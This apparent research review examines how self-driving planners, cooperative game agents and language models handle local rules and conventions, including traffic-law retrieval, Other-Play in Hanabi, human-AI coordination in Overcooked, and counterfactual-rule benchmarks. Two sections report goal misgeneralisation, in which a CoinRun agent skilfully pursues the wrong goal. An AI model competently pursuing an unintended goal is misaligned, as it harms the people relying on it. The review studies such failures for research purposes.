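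The researchers also trained a planner called GPT-Driver on nuScenes driving recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. LLaDA reduced the planner's average error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and its collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These differences are too small to show that the handbook helped. There may also have been little room for improvement, since the planner's error was already low and the recorded car started on the correct side of the road.

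They also checked 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians, and found no dangerous instructions. But drivers should stop at red lights in every country, so GPT-4 could pass this test without using the handbook.

One of the paper's examples shows how LLaDA can fail on a local rule. A Californian is driving on a German motorway when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, and LLaDA's new plan is to move to the right. Li and colleagues present this as an adaptation to Germany, but they say that pulling over to the right is the American rule. German drivers must form a corridor, with those in the leftmost lane moving left and everyone else moving right. A driver in the leftmost lane who followed LLaDA's plan could block the emergency vehicle.

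Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaDA is too slow to control a car and depends on accurate descriptions of the scene. A human driver who doesn't know that a rule has changed may also never ask it for help.

### Retrieving the right law

LLaDA's keyword search can miss a rule if the handbook uses different words for the same thing. In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) search by meaning instead. Their system converts a description of the scene and each paragraph of the law into lists of numbers, then picks the closest paragraphs and then the five closest sentences. A language model uses these to judge whether each possible action is legal and safe. For Boston, the documents included state law, city rules, the driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms.

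The researchers wrote 30 scenarios with 76 possible actions in total. The language model judged 82% of the actions correctly without the documents and 100% with them. For example, the documents supplied the rule that Massachusetts allows a left turn on red from one one-way street into another. However, the researchers drew the scenarios from the Boston rules and the driver's manual, which favours a system that searches those documents. The system also got 32 of 35 nuScenes samples right, all of which the researchers had selected for their relevance to traffic law.

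Cai and colleagues adapted the system to Singapore just by swapping the documents, and it then correctly rejected a right turn on red. They show only this one case and don't say whether the language model would have rejected the turn anyway.

Retrieval and judgement took 2 seconds when the system gave a full explanation, or 0.67 seconds when it gave only the verdicts and rule numbers. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67. Cai and colleagues therefore propose using the system for high-level decisions and faster programs for steering and braking. In their road test in Los Angeles, a human drove while the system ran. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists delay and invented content among the weaknesses of this approach.

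Ma and colleagues measured how much a perfect search for the relevant local rule could help. They asked vision-language models their questions from six countries, with and without the relevant clause of the local rules. The clause raised InternVL3-8B's overall accuracy from 61.0% to 77.2%. On questions about what the model could see in Japanese scenes, its accuracy rose from 17.6% to 95.8%. Evidently, the model had detected many of the signs but didn't know what they meant. Asking it to reason step by step without the clause lowered its overall accuracy to 57.4%.

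The clause also reveals some of the answers. InternVL3-8B scored 65.5% with the clause but no picture, more than it did with the picture alone. Results for planning, which matter most for a car, were mixed. In the four countries that drive on the left, InternVL3-8B's average planning accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.0% with the clause, while Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 67.4% to 82.4%.

The models were noticeably less accurate when given a mismatched rule. They tended to follow whatever rule they received without checking it against the scene, which could be dangerous near a border if the system loads the wrong country's law. Giving the model the full handbook for all six countries was not reliably better than giving it only the relevant clause, because with the full handbook it had to find the right rule itself.

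*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to improve the search for applicable laws by sorting laws and driving scenes into the same set of categories. It then turns the matching laws into specific requirements for the car. The paper applies this method to Chinese traffic law, using a benchmark of 5,897 scenarios.

### Storing the rules or training them in

A developer can also train the rules into the model, so that it doesn't have to look them up while driving. Ma and colleagues used two copies of the same model. One copy, the "teacher", received the local rules with each question. The other, the "student", was trained to give similar answers without them. They replaced every country's name in the rules with "this country", so the student had to learn from the picture which rules applied. InternVL3-8B then scored 77.3% without any rules in the prompt, about the same as the original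 model with them. The training data came from the same six countries as the test, so this does not show how the model would perform in other countries.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) puts the rules into the reward instead. The researchers wrote traffic rules in logical form. A program checks whether a proposed action would break any of them, and training rewards actions that pass. The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, cutting failures by about two thirds, though the score covers only the rules the researchers encoded.

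Rules inside a model are hard to replace when the law changes. *MILD* (2026), which describes an assistant for drivers, argues that building the rules into the model would make maintenance "brittle and expensive", and keeps them in a separate store. *DriveMCP* (2026) does the same with "rulepacks" for Germany and Great Britain. Each contains extracts from the traffic code, tables of signs, the unit of speed and the side of the road to drive on. A developer can add a country without retraining the whole system, and a version number records which rules the system used for each piece of advice. Because the pack states the driving side, the system doesn't have to infer it from the handbook's text.

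### Working out the convention by watching others

A visitor without a handbook could still notice that everyone else is driving on the left. Suppose a self-driving car from a country that keeps right initially assigns a 99% probability, or odds of 99 to 1, to the same rule applying in a new place. It then meets several cars on the left. Each sighting is nine times as likely under a keep-left rule as under a keep-right rule, perhaps because 90% of sightings would be on the left under the first rule and 10% under the second. The 10% allows for overtaking and for cars steering around obstacles.

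By Bayes' rule, each sighting multiplies the odds in favour of keeping left by nine. After n sightings, the odds are 9ⁿ to 99:

| Cars seen on the left | Belief that the rule is to keep left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 98.5% |

Observing four other cars is enough to overturn the car's strong belief. After two, its belief is close to evenly split, and slowing down would be safer than committing to either side.

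The calculation assumes that the sightings are independent. If four cars are following one another around a parked lorry, they are closer to one sighting than four, and the belief should be nearer 8.3% than 98.5%. A model that receives ten camera images a second could make the same mistake in under half a second by counting one car four times. Sightings are also not independent in a simulator where copies of one policy drive all the cars.

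On an empty road the car sees no other traffic, so the belief stays at 1% and the car keeps right. The same happens on a one-way street, where cars may use the left lane under either rule. If the car starts out certain of its home rule, no number of sightings will change its belief, because zero times nine is still zero. A model trained in only one country could be in roughly this position, since nothing in its training required a second rule.

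Subtler customs take much longer to detect. Suppose drivers let a merging car in 60% of the time in one city and 40% of the time in another. Each sighting changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and some sightings will favor the wrong city. A visiting car would need about 108 independent sightings on average to collect as much evidence as the four cars on the left provided. Seeing that many merges might take weeks, and the car could be causing friction in the meantime.

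### A pedestrian model moved to more courteous traffic

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) studies a convention of this subtler kind, how readily drivers yield to pedestrians. Its simulated pedestrian learns by trial and error to cross a road in the CARLA driving simulator. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses whether to stop, walk, run or step back, based on noisy estimates of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side and loses 120 if a vehicle hits it, with smaller penalties for delay, near misses and effort.

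The researchers switched off driver yielding during the original training, so the pedestrian could not rely on drivers to give way. It crossed successfully in 82.3% of 10,000 attempts, and vehicles hit it in 7.5%. The researchers then moved the pedestrian to a setting where drivers yielded much more. Collision risk there was already low before further training. After further training, the pedestrian hesitated less, abandoned fewer crossings and walked more steadily, with less running and stepping back.

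The new setting also had a different map, slower vehicles and lighter traffic, any of which could make a pedestrian more relaxed, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from drivers yielding. Wang, Ebel and colleagues did not test the opposite move, which could be more dangerous. A cautious pedestrian among courteous drivers loses some time, but one who has learned to expect courtesy could step in front of a car that will not stop.

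The pedestrian adapted to the new norm through continued training. It could not have inferred the norm by watching, because its inputs include nothing about how earlier drivers behaved. But it does respond to what each driver is doing. In a separate test, it started to cross sooner when a car braked early and stopped 8 metres away than when the car stopped 4 metres away. This may be enough to cross safely when an approaching car is in clear view, even without knowing what most local drivers do, but it would not help a car choose which side of an empty road to drive on.

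### What each method needs and what it can reach

| Method | What it needs | Law | Custom | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location input | Recordings of drivers in every region | As far as local drivers obey it | Yes, if it appears often enough in the recordings | Yes |
| Written code | Current legal text and an accurate description of the scene | Yes, if the search finds the right rule | Only what someone has written down | General rules for types of junction, but not particular streets |
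| Watching others | Other road users, and a model that has learned what the alternatives look like | Only as others follow it | Yes, but slowly for subtle customs | A little, from the paths that others take |

The methods could be combined. A car could use its location to choose a rulepack, then treat a stream of oncoming cars on the side where it doesn't expect them as a sign that it has chosen the wrong one.

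Local conventions can also conflict with written rules. In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic, although the written rule gives priority to traffic going straight. Zhu and colleagues show AnyD giving way to a car making this turn, as local drivers do. A system that relied on the traffic code would have reason to go. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes this tension between lawful and natural driving as unresolved. Cars that follow the law strictly may disrupt traffic or let aggressive drivers exploit them, while cars that adapt to the people around them may break the law.

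## Game-playing agents given unfamiliar partners or altered levels

In a game, researchers can change the other players' convention and nothing else, so any drop in the score comes from the convention.

### The two-driver game

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to their own left or right. The table shows what each driver gets:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
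|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | −10 |
| Keep right | −10 | 1 |

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) treats a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. For example, if everyone keeps left, a driver who switches alone sees their payoff drop from 1 to −10, so nobody has a reason to switch. The same is true if everyone keeps right. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, meaning that no driver can do better by switching alone.

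An agent that learns this game by self-play will settle on one side, depending on its random start, and score a perfect 1 with its copy. If it is then paired with an agent from another run that settled on the other side, both get −10, although neither has lost any skill. In a large population split evenly between the two sides, the average cross-play score is −4.5. No self-play test would reveal the problem, because every agent scores 1 in self-play.

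Self-play has produced superhuman players of games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that an opponent who departs from the best strategy in such a game only helps the agent, whereas a partner's unexpected move in a cooperative game can hurt both players.

### Hanabi with a stranger

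Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much incompatible conventions hurt play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or number. They try to lay out cards of five colours in order, for up to 25 points. Hints are limited, so agents that train together develop codes. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

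The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design:

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether its cards are playable. The standard agents lost almost 90% of their score when they changed partners. The rules stayed the same and the new partners were just as skilled, so incompatible codes must explain nearly all of the loss.

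Other-Play reduces it by training each agent with relabelled versions of its partner. Standard self-play looks for the policies π¹ and π² that maximise the team's expected score, J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead aims to

maximise E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 relabellings. During training, each player gets its own random recolouring of the cards. A code like "blue means play your fifth card" then stops working, because the partner may receive the hint as red.

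Agents trained with Other-Play, which relabels colours during training, can still learn conventions that treat all colours alike. One such agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play also requires the developer to know the relabellings in advance. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents learned the relabellings instead, and 11 of these were enough for good cross-play, meaning play between independently trained agents.

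Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club to play with two agents. The people averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed, so doing well with such partners does not guarantee doing well with people.

It may be a better guide to how well an agent will play with agents from another developer. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared 11 implementations of Other-Play in another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. The study covered only one game and one method, and all the implementations came from the same researchers.

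### Why Other-Play cannot choose a side of the road

Hu and colleagues illustrate their method, Other-Play, with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they choose the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents from different training runs match only about one time in nine. Other-Play picks the tenth lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out.

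In the two-driver game, swapping left and right leaves the rules unchanged, so Other-Play swaps the partner's sides half the time. An agent that keeps left with probability p matches an ordinary copy of itself with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a swapped copy with probability 2p(1 − p). These average to ½ for every p, so the objective is −4.5 whether the agent always keeps left, always keeps right or tosses a coin, and training does not favor any of them.

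If each driver could also stop, for a payoff of 0 whatever the other did, Other-Play would choose stopping. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game. The pair scores 2 for matching on either of two actions, -2 for mismatching on them, and 1 if either player takes a third action. Other-Play picks the third action. Choosing the safe action is sensible for two strangers who meet once, but if every driver in a city stopped, traffic would not move.

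Forkel and colleagues found that arbitrary codes can also be prevented by a simpler method, which is to enlarge the small bonus that many training programs give agents for keeping their choices random. They proved that, for policies stored as a table, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats interchangeable actions alike. In Hanabi, an ordinary training method with an unusually large bonus achieved close to perfect cross-play, better than all earlier specialised methods. But treating left and right alike in the two-driver game means tossing a coin, which again averages −4.5. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced very poor players.

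The rules of the two-driver game don't determine which side Singapore uses, so no method can work it out from those rules alone. Real roads also have arrows painted on the lanes. A policy of following them works equally well on a street and on its mirror image, so Other-Play could in principle learn it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses shared surroundings in a similar way. It trains agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects as their partners, and reports better coordination with strangers.

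### Twenty observations of local traffic

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave their agents a little evidence about the existing convention. In their traffic game, ten agents move around a grid and see only the other agents nearby. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal, and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Two incompatible conventions emerged across 20 separate self-play runs, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents scored well with their training partners but worse among agents that followed the other convention.

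The researchers then trained new agents by self-play with an additional term for matching observed behaviour:

maximise (expected reward) + λ Σ log π(a|s), summed over the observed pairs (s, a)

Each pair consists of a situation s and the action a that a member of the existing group took in it. The extra term, weighted here by λ = 1, raises the probability of those actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich placed each new agent among nine agents that had already settled on a convention. Twenty observed actions, two from each of the ten agents in the existing group, were enough for the new agent to learn the correct side of the road. Behaviour cloning from the same 20 actions did not produce a competent driver.

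A few observations can be enough because the agent learns to drive through self-play and needs the data only to tell which of two conventions is in force. There were many more possible conventions in a language game where one agent had to tell another which of three landmarks to approach. It could use any of 20 symbols, which allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes. Adding observations to self-play also worked there, but it took more of them.

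The observations also helped in a hunting game where two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. With self-play alone, agents always settled on collecting plants, the worse convention, because hunting a stag is useless until the partner also hunts. Agents given observations of stag hunters often learned to hunt.

The method assumes that the existing group follows a stable convention, and all the partners in these tests were trained agents, which are more consistent than human drivers. The method also needs data from the target setting, so it is not zero-shot transfer. NOMAD used no such data, and the cross-play test by Wang and colleagues only paired their policies with one another.

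### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks must move around the ring without blocking each other. Self-play agents usually relied on both cooks moving in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept doing so until the person gave way.

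The researchers also trained an agent with a model of a human player. They cloned this model from half of their recorded games, of which there were about 16 per kitchen, and cloned a second model from the other half for testing. Self-play agents did far worse with the test model than with copies of themselves.

Part of that drop came from the human model's weaker play. The researchers trained another agent directly with that model to estimate what a well-matched partner could achieve. The self-play agents scored well below this agent, so the human model's mistakes cannot explain the whole drop. The remaining gap reflects both conventions and other differences, such as how often the human model paused or got stuck.

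In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this was because people, unlike the cloned model, could learn to work around the self-play agents' habits. People around a self-driving car may adapt to it in the same way, although the first few encounters could be dangerous.

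*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players by training models to imitate recorded games, then training them further. Without a constraint in the second stage, the stand-ins played poorly or were incompatible with people.

### Many kitchens and many partners

Carroll and colleagues suspected that an agent trained on a wide range of kitchens might learn more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agent trained only with copies of itself. When paired with people, it still scored higher than agents that had trained with varied partners in a single kitchen. Participants also rated it the best partner of all the agents. One plausible reason is that a habit like "always go clockwise" is useless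 in many kitchens, so the agent has to respond to where its partner is.

Training agents in varied environments does not remove every arbitrary convention. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained several agents by self-play on many kitchens and found that some still moved clockwise around the ring-shaped kitchen while others moved anticlockwise. They then trained a new agent with this mixed population, so it had to cope with both habits. They also trained it to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

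In a simpler game, two agents get a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. This is the two-driver game with a milder penalty. With new partners and new goal locations, the method of Jha and colleagues scored about half as much as the new method. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the other five kinds had.

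This is probably the best evidence so far that an agent can cope with an unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar place at once. It is less clear that the agent works out its partner's convention, because Zhang and colleagues found that its internal state tracked the partner's skill rather than that partner's intentions. They say its performance depends on how varied the training partners and kitchens are. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) add variety more efficiently by blocking some states of the game during training, and also report good results with people.

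### When the coin moves

An agent trained without a partner can also learn the wrong rule. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

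In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. For example, one game-playing agent was meant to learn to get a coin but learned to go right instead. Both behaviours had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The coin still earned the reward after it moved, so the right answer for each scene was the same as before. The problem was covariate shift, in which test scenes never occurred in training, rather than a changed convention. A developer can therefore fix it with more varied data from the same game. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More varied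 data from Boston would not teach a car to keep left, because keeping right is correct there.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned to pursue the coin after continuing to train on the altered levels without any reward information from them. Such levels can show that the coin is no longer at the end of the level, but not which of the two earns the reward, so the preference for the coin must have come from the method or the earlier training.

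### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

A low score alone does not show whether an agent has lost its skill or is skilfully following the wrong rule. The difference is easy to see in CoinRun, where an agent that dies or gets stuck has lost its skill, while one that passes the coin and reaches the end has kept it. Langosco and colleagues argue that the second failure may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can bring about much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

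They also propose a formal test, which asks whether a goal or a fixed set of reactions better explains the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over possible sets of reactions d

Here η is the probability given to each goal or set of reactions before observing the path. If the score is low but p_agent is larger than p_device, the agent is probably pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the researchers moved the goal and examined a path that still led to its old location. The test gave a 99.99% probability that this path was goal-directed, but only 6.7% for a path that got stuck after the starting point changed.

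This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings, and Langosco and colleagues note that it does not naturally fit systems with several agents. It is more practical to change the environment so that the possible goals lead to different behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there.

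The equivalent test for a convention is to pair the agent with partners who follow its old rule. If an agent in the two-driver game scores −10 among drivers who keep left and 1 among drivers who keep right, it has kept its skill but is following the wrong convention. If it does badly with both groups, something else is wrong. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a mirrored map of Singapore. The gain from mirroring was small, which suggests lost skill more than competent driving on the wrong side.

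## Language models tested under changed rules

A prompt can change a rule as cleanly as a game can, and it can also state the new rule, so a language model doesn't have to work it out from a partner's moves. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used such prompts in *Reasoning or Reciting?* to test whether models had learned general skills or only the usual version of each task.

### The same task under a different rule

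Wu and colleagues write a task as f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the assumed set of rules. A "counterfactual" task keeps f but replaces the default w with another, which the prompt describes. This is concept shift with the new rules added to the input, so the model has all the information it needs to answer correctly.

One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In 27 + 62, the last digits, 7 and 2, add up to nine, which is written 10 in base 9, so the 0 stays and the 1 is carried. The carried 1 plus 2 and 6 is also nine, so the answer is 100. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 89, which is not a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

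A model that adds in base 10 when told to use base 9 will still get some sums right. For example, 23 + 41 is 64 in both bases, because neither column reaches nine. The same is true of about 24% of all sums of two two-digit base-9 numbers.

The researchers changed the rules of ten other tasks in similar ways. They invented a programming language, ThonPy, that is identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. When asked for item 1, a model that applies Python's numbering will pick the second item instead of the first. In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. A knight normally starts on b1 and can jump to c3, but after the swap b1 holds a bishop, which can't make that move.

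A model could fail these tasks because it misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one, since 10 should follow 8. For ThonPy, they used simple list look-ups, and for chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. If a model passes the check but fails the task, misreading the rule is probably not the reason.

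"Reasoning or Recitation?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all now obsolete. The models did consistently worse under the changed rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so it had understood the rules it then failed to apply. When GPT-3.5 had to write code that drew objects upside down, the share of its programs with valid syntax fell from 99% to 62%.

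Most scores under the changed rules were still better than chance, so the models had some general skill. Putting up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-4's base-9 and base-10 scores but did not close it, and the benefit was levelling off by 16 examples.

### Retests on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, do much better on some tasks of this kind. The most useful retest is *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It gave 11 models computer programs with a formal definition of every symbol and asked for the final value of each variable.

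The researchers changed the definitions in two ways. In the "swapped" version, familiar operators traded meanings, so + meant subtraction and − meant addition. In the "new symbols" version, characters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators, and the definitions specified what each one did. The researchers also checked whether the models could match the formal definitions to plain English descriptions, and most did so almost perfectly.

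The table shows the percentage of programs for which selected models got the final values right. People wrote the short programs (median 19 lines), and a program generated the long ones (median 794 lines).

| Model | Programs | Usual rules | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| QwQ 32B | Short | 98 | 71 | 82 |
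| o3-mini | Short | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Short | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 69 | 26 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long | 51 | 14 | 23 |

Swapping the operators' meanings barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on short programs but lowered it by 43 points on long ones. Scores also depended on how the researchers wrote the definitions. With more detailed definitions, QwQ scored 7% on the swapped version and o3-mini scored 63%.

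*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested open models on a related task, deciding whether a program contains an error under the supplied definitions. The models did especially badly in both the swapped and the new-symbol versions, so replacing familiar symbols doesn't always make a changed rule easy to follow.

Good models no longer reliably fail at arithmetic in unusual bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a test across number bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave eight open-weight reasoning models problems in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of one to ten digits and 32 attempts at each problem. The base-7 prompts stated the carrying rule. Every model solved every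 base-10 addition at least once, but on average a model failed all 32 attempts on 40% of the base-7 multiplications.

That comparison changes both the base and the operation, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from base 7. The models also had a limit of 10,240 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. They used an average of 7,391 on base-7 multiplication, so some attempts may have reached the limit before finishing.

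Models also make mistakes in ordinary base-10 addition, as Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic*. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Misaligned digits and failures to carry explained between 63% and 92% of their errors. A low score on long base-7 sums is therefore weak evidence of a base-10 habit unless the same model does well on base-10 sums of the same length.

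Changing facts instead of rules gives a similar pattern. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered database tables so that they contradicted common knowledge. GPT-5.4-Mini was as accurate on the altered tables as on the originals when it only had to look up one cell. Its accuracy on the altered tables was 10.13 points lower for questions that required combining tables and 18.92 points lower for the hardest questions. Small models can have large gaps even after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions included rules that contradicted what it had memorised.

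The best of these models now do almost as well under changed rules as under the usual ones on short problems, but they still do worse when they have to apply the changed rule through many steps. The retests use different tasks from those of 2023, so they don't measure the improvement precisely. They also leave out the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better on the long programs too.

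### Are unfamiliar rules just harder?

A lower score under an unfamiliar rule doesn't show that a model is still applying the rule it learned in training, because the unfamiliar rule may be harder to apply. People who can add would also do worse in base 9 than in base 10.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people might also do worse under changed rules in a fixed amount of time, but not necessarily if they had ample time to think and revise. They acknowledge that their prompts may not have given the models enough room to work through the tasks, and that some of the changed tasks may be inherently harder. For instance, base-11 addition uses one more digit than base-10 addition.

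Their results for different bases are better evidence. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 is much further from base 10 than base 9 is, and it needs six extra digits, usually written as letters. But it is common in computing, so it probably appeared far more often than base 9 in the models' training data. Familiarity seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the arithmetic.

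Thimmaiah and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On short programs, the instruction raised its accuracy from 29% to 75% under the usual rules and from 12% to 56% with new symbols. It didn't help with swapped operators, whose definitions contradicted their usual meanings. Accuracy there was 4% without the instruction and 3% with it.

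These results show that a conflict with an old rule causes errors beyond those caused by unfamiliarity. They don't show that models are worse than people at adapting to changed rules, because people would probably also find it more confusing to subtract whenever they see a plus sign than to learn a new symbol for subtraction. Still, wrong advice on Canadian tax is a problem for whoever needs it, even if a person trained in American tax might make the same mistake.

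### Questions that leave out the country

The prompts so far included the rule, but people who ask a chatbot about unemployment insurance usually want the model to supply it, and they may not mention where they live.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested which country models assume when a prompt doesn't indicate one. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as taxes, labour protections, healthcare and pensions, and removed every clue to the country. Seven models, four developed in the United States and three in China, answered each prompt in both English and Mandarin Chinese under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give a single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers.

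With no added instruction, about 24% of the answers to English prompts used only US rules, and most of the others compared several countries or stayed general. When the models were instructed to give a single answer, the US share rose to 74.5%. Answers to Chinese prompts were based on China's rules about 51% of the time without that instruction and 53.3% of the time with it.

The language of the question mattered more than where the model was developed. Under the single-answer instruction, models developed in China used US rules for 81.1% of the English prompts, compared with 69.6% for models developed in the United States. An English speaker in Canada may therefore get US rules from either group of models, and a Chinese speaker in Canada may get China's rules.

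These percentages are not error rates, because a question that names no country has no single right answer. One person labelled all the answers, but a second person labelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 125. The prompts were short phrases such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", whereas a real user would often give more context.

Wang and Suresh did not test what happens when the user names the country, so their results don't show how well the models know Canadian or German law. They recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, applies a similar standard. An answer fails if it treats US agencies, laws or dollar limits as universal when the question gives no sign of an American context, but it can pass if it clearly warns that the information applies to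 the United States. If the question mentions the NHS, the answer should use British rules.

### Medical guidelines for a named region

Medical guidelines differ between countries even when doctors rely on the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines estimate fracture risk from bone density and a tool with about 10 variables. German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age. The paper attributes such differences partly to social and economic conditions and to preferences, so a guideline is not purely a convention. A model can still give the wrong advice if it follows the wrong country's guideline.

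In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the guidance for a region named in the prompt. They compared the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, on 82 topics. The editions might differ on the threshold for a diagnosis, the first drug to try or the maximum dose. The researchers used these differences to generate 731 pairs of patient cases, each pair with a US and an International version.

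They tested seven Gemini models. The table shows the average percentage of answers that followed the correct region's guidance. Some figures come from adding or subtracting the published average changes.

| Information in the prompt | US cases | International cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and region | 69.2 | 58.1 | 11.1 |
| With web search | 68.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 |
| With the region's guideline | 82.4 | 77.0 | 5.4 |

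Even with the region named, the models gave unsatisfactory answers in about 42% of the International cases, compared with 31% of the US cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues note that an answer might mention an NHS pathway or tell the patient's carers to call 999, the British emergency number, while applying a criterion more typical of the United States. A reader could easily assume from the local vocabulary that the medical advice was local too.

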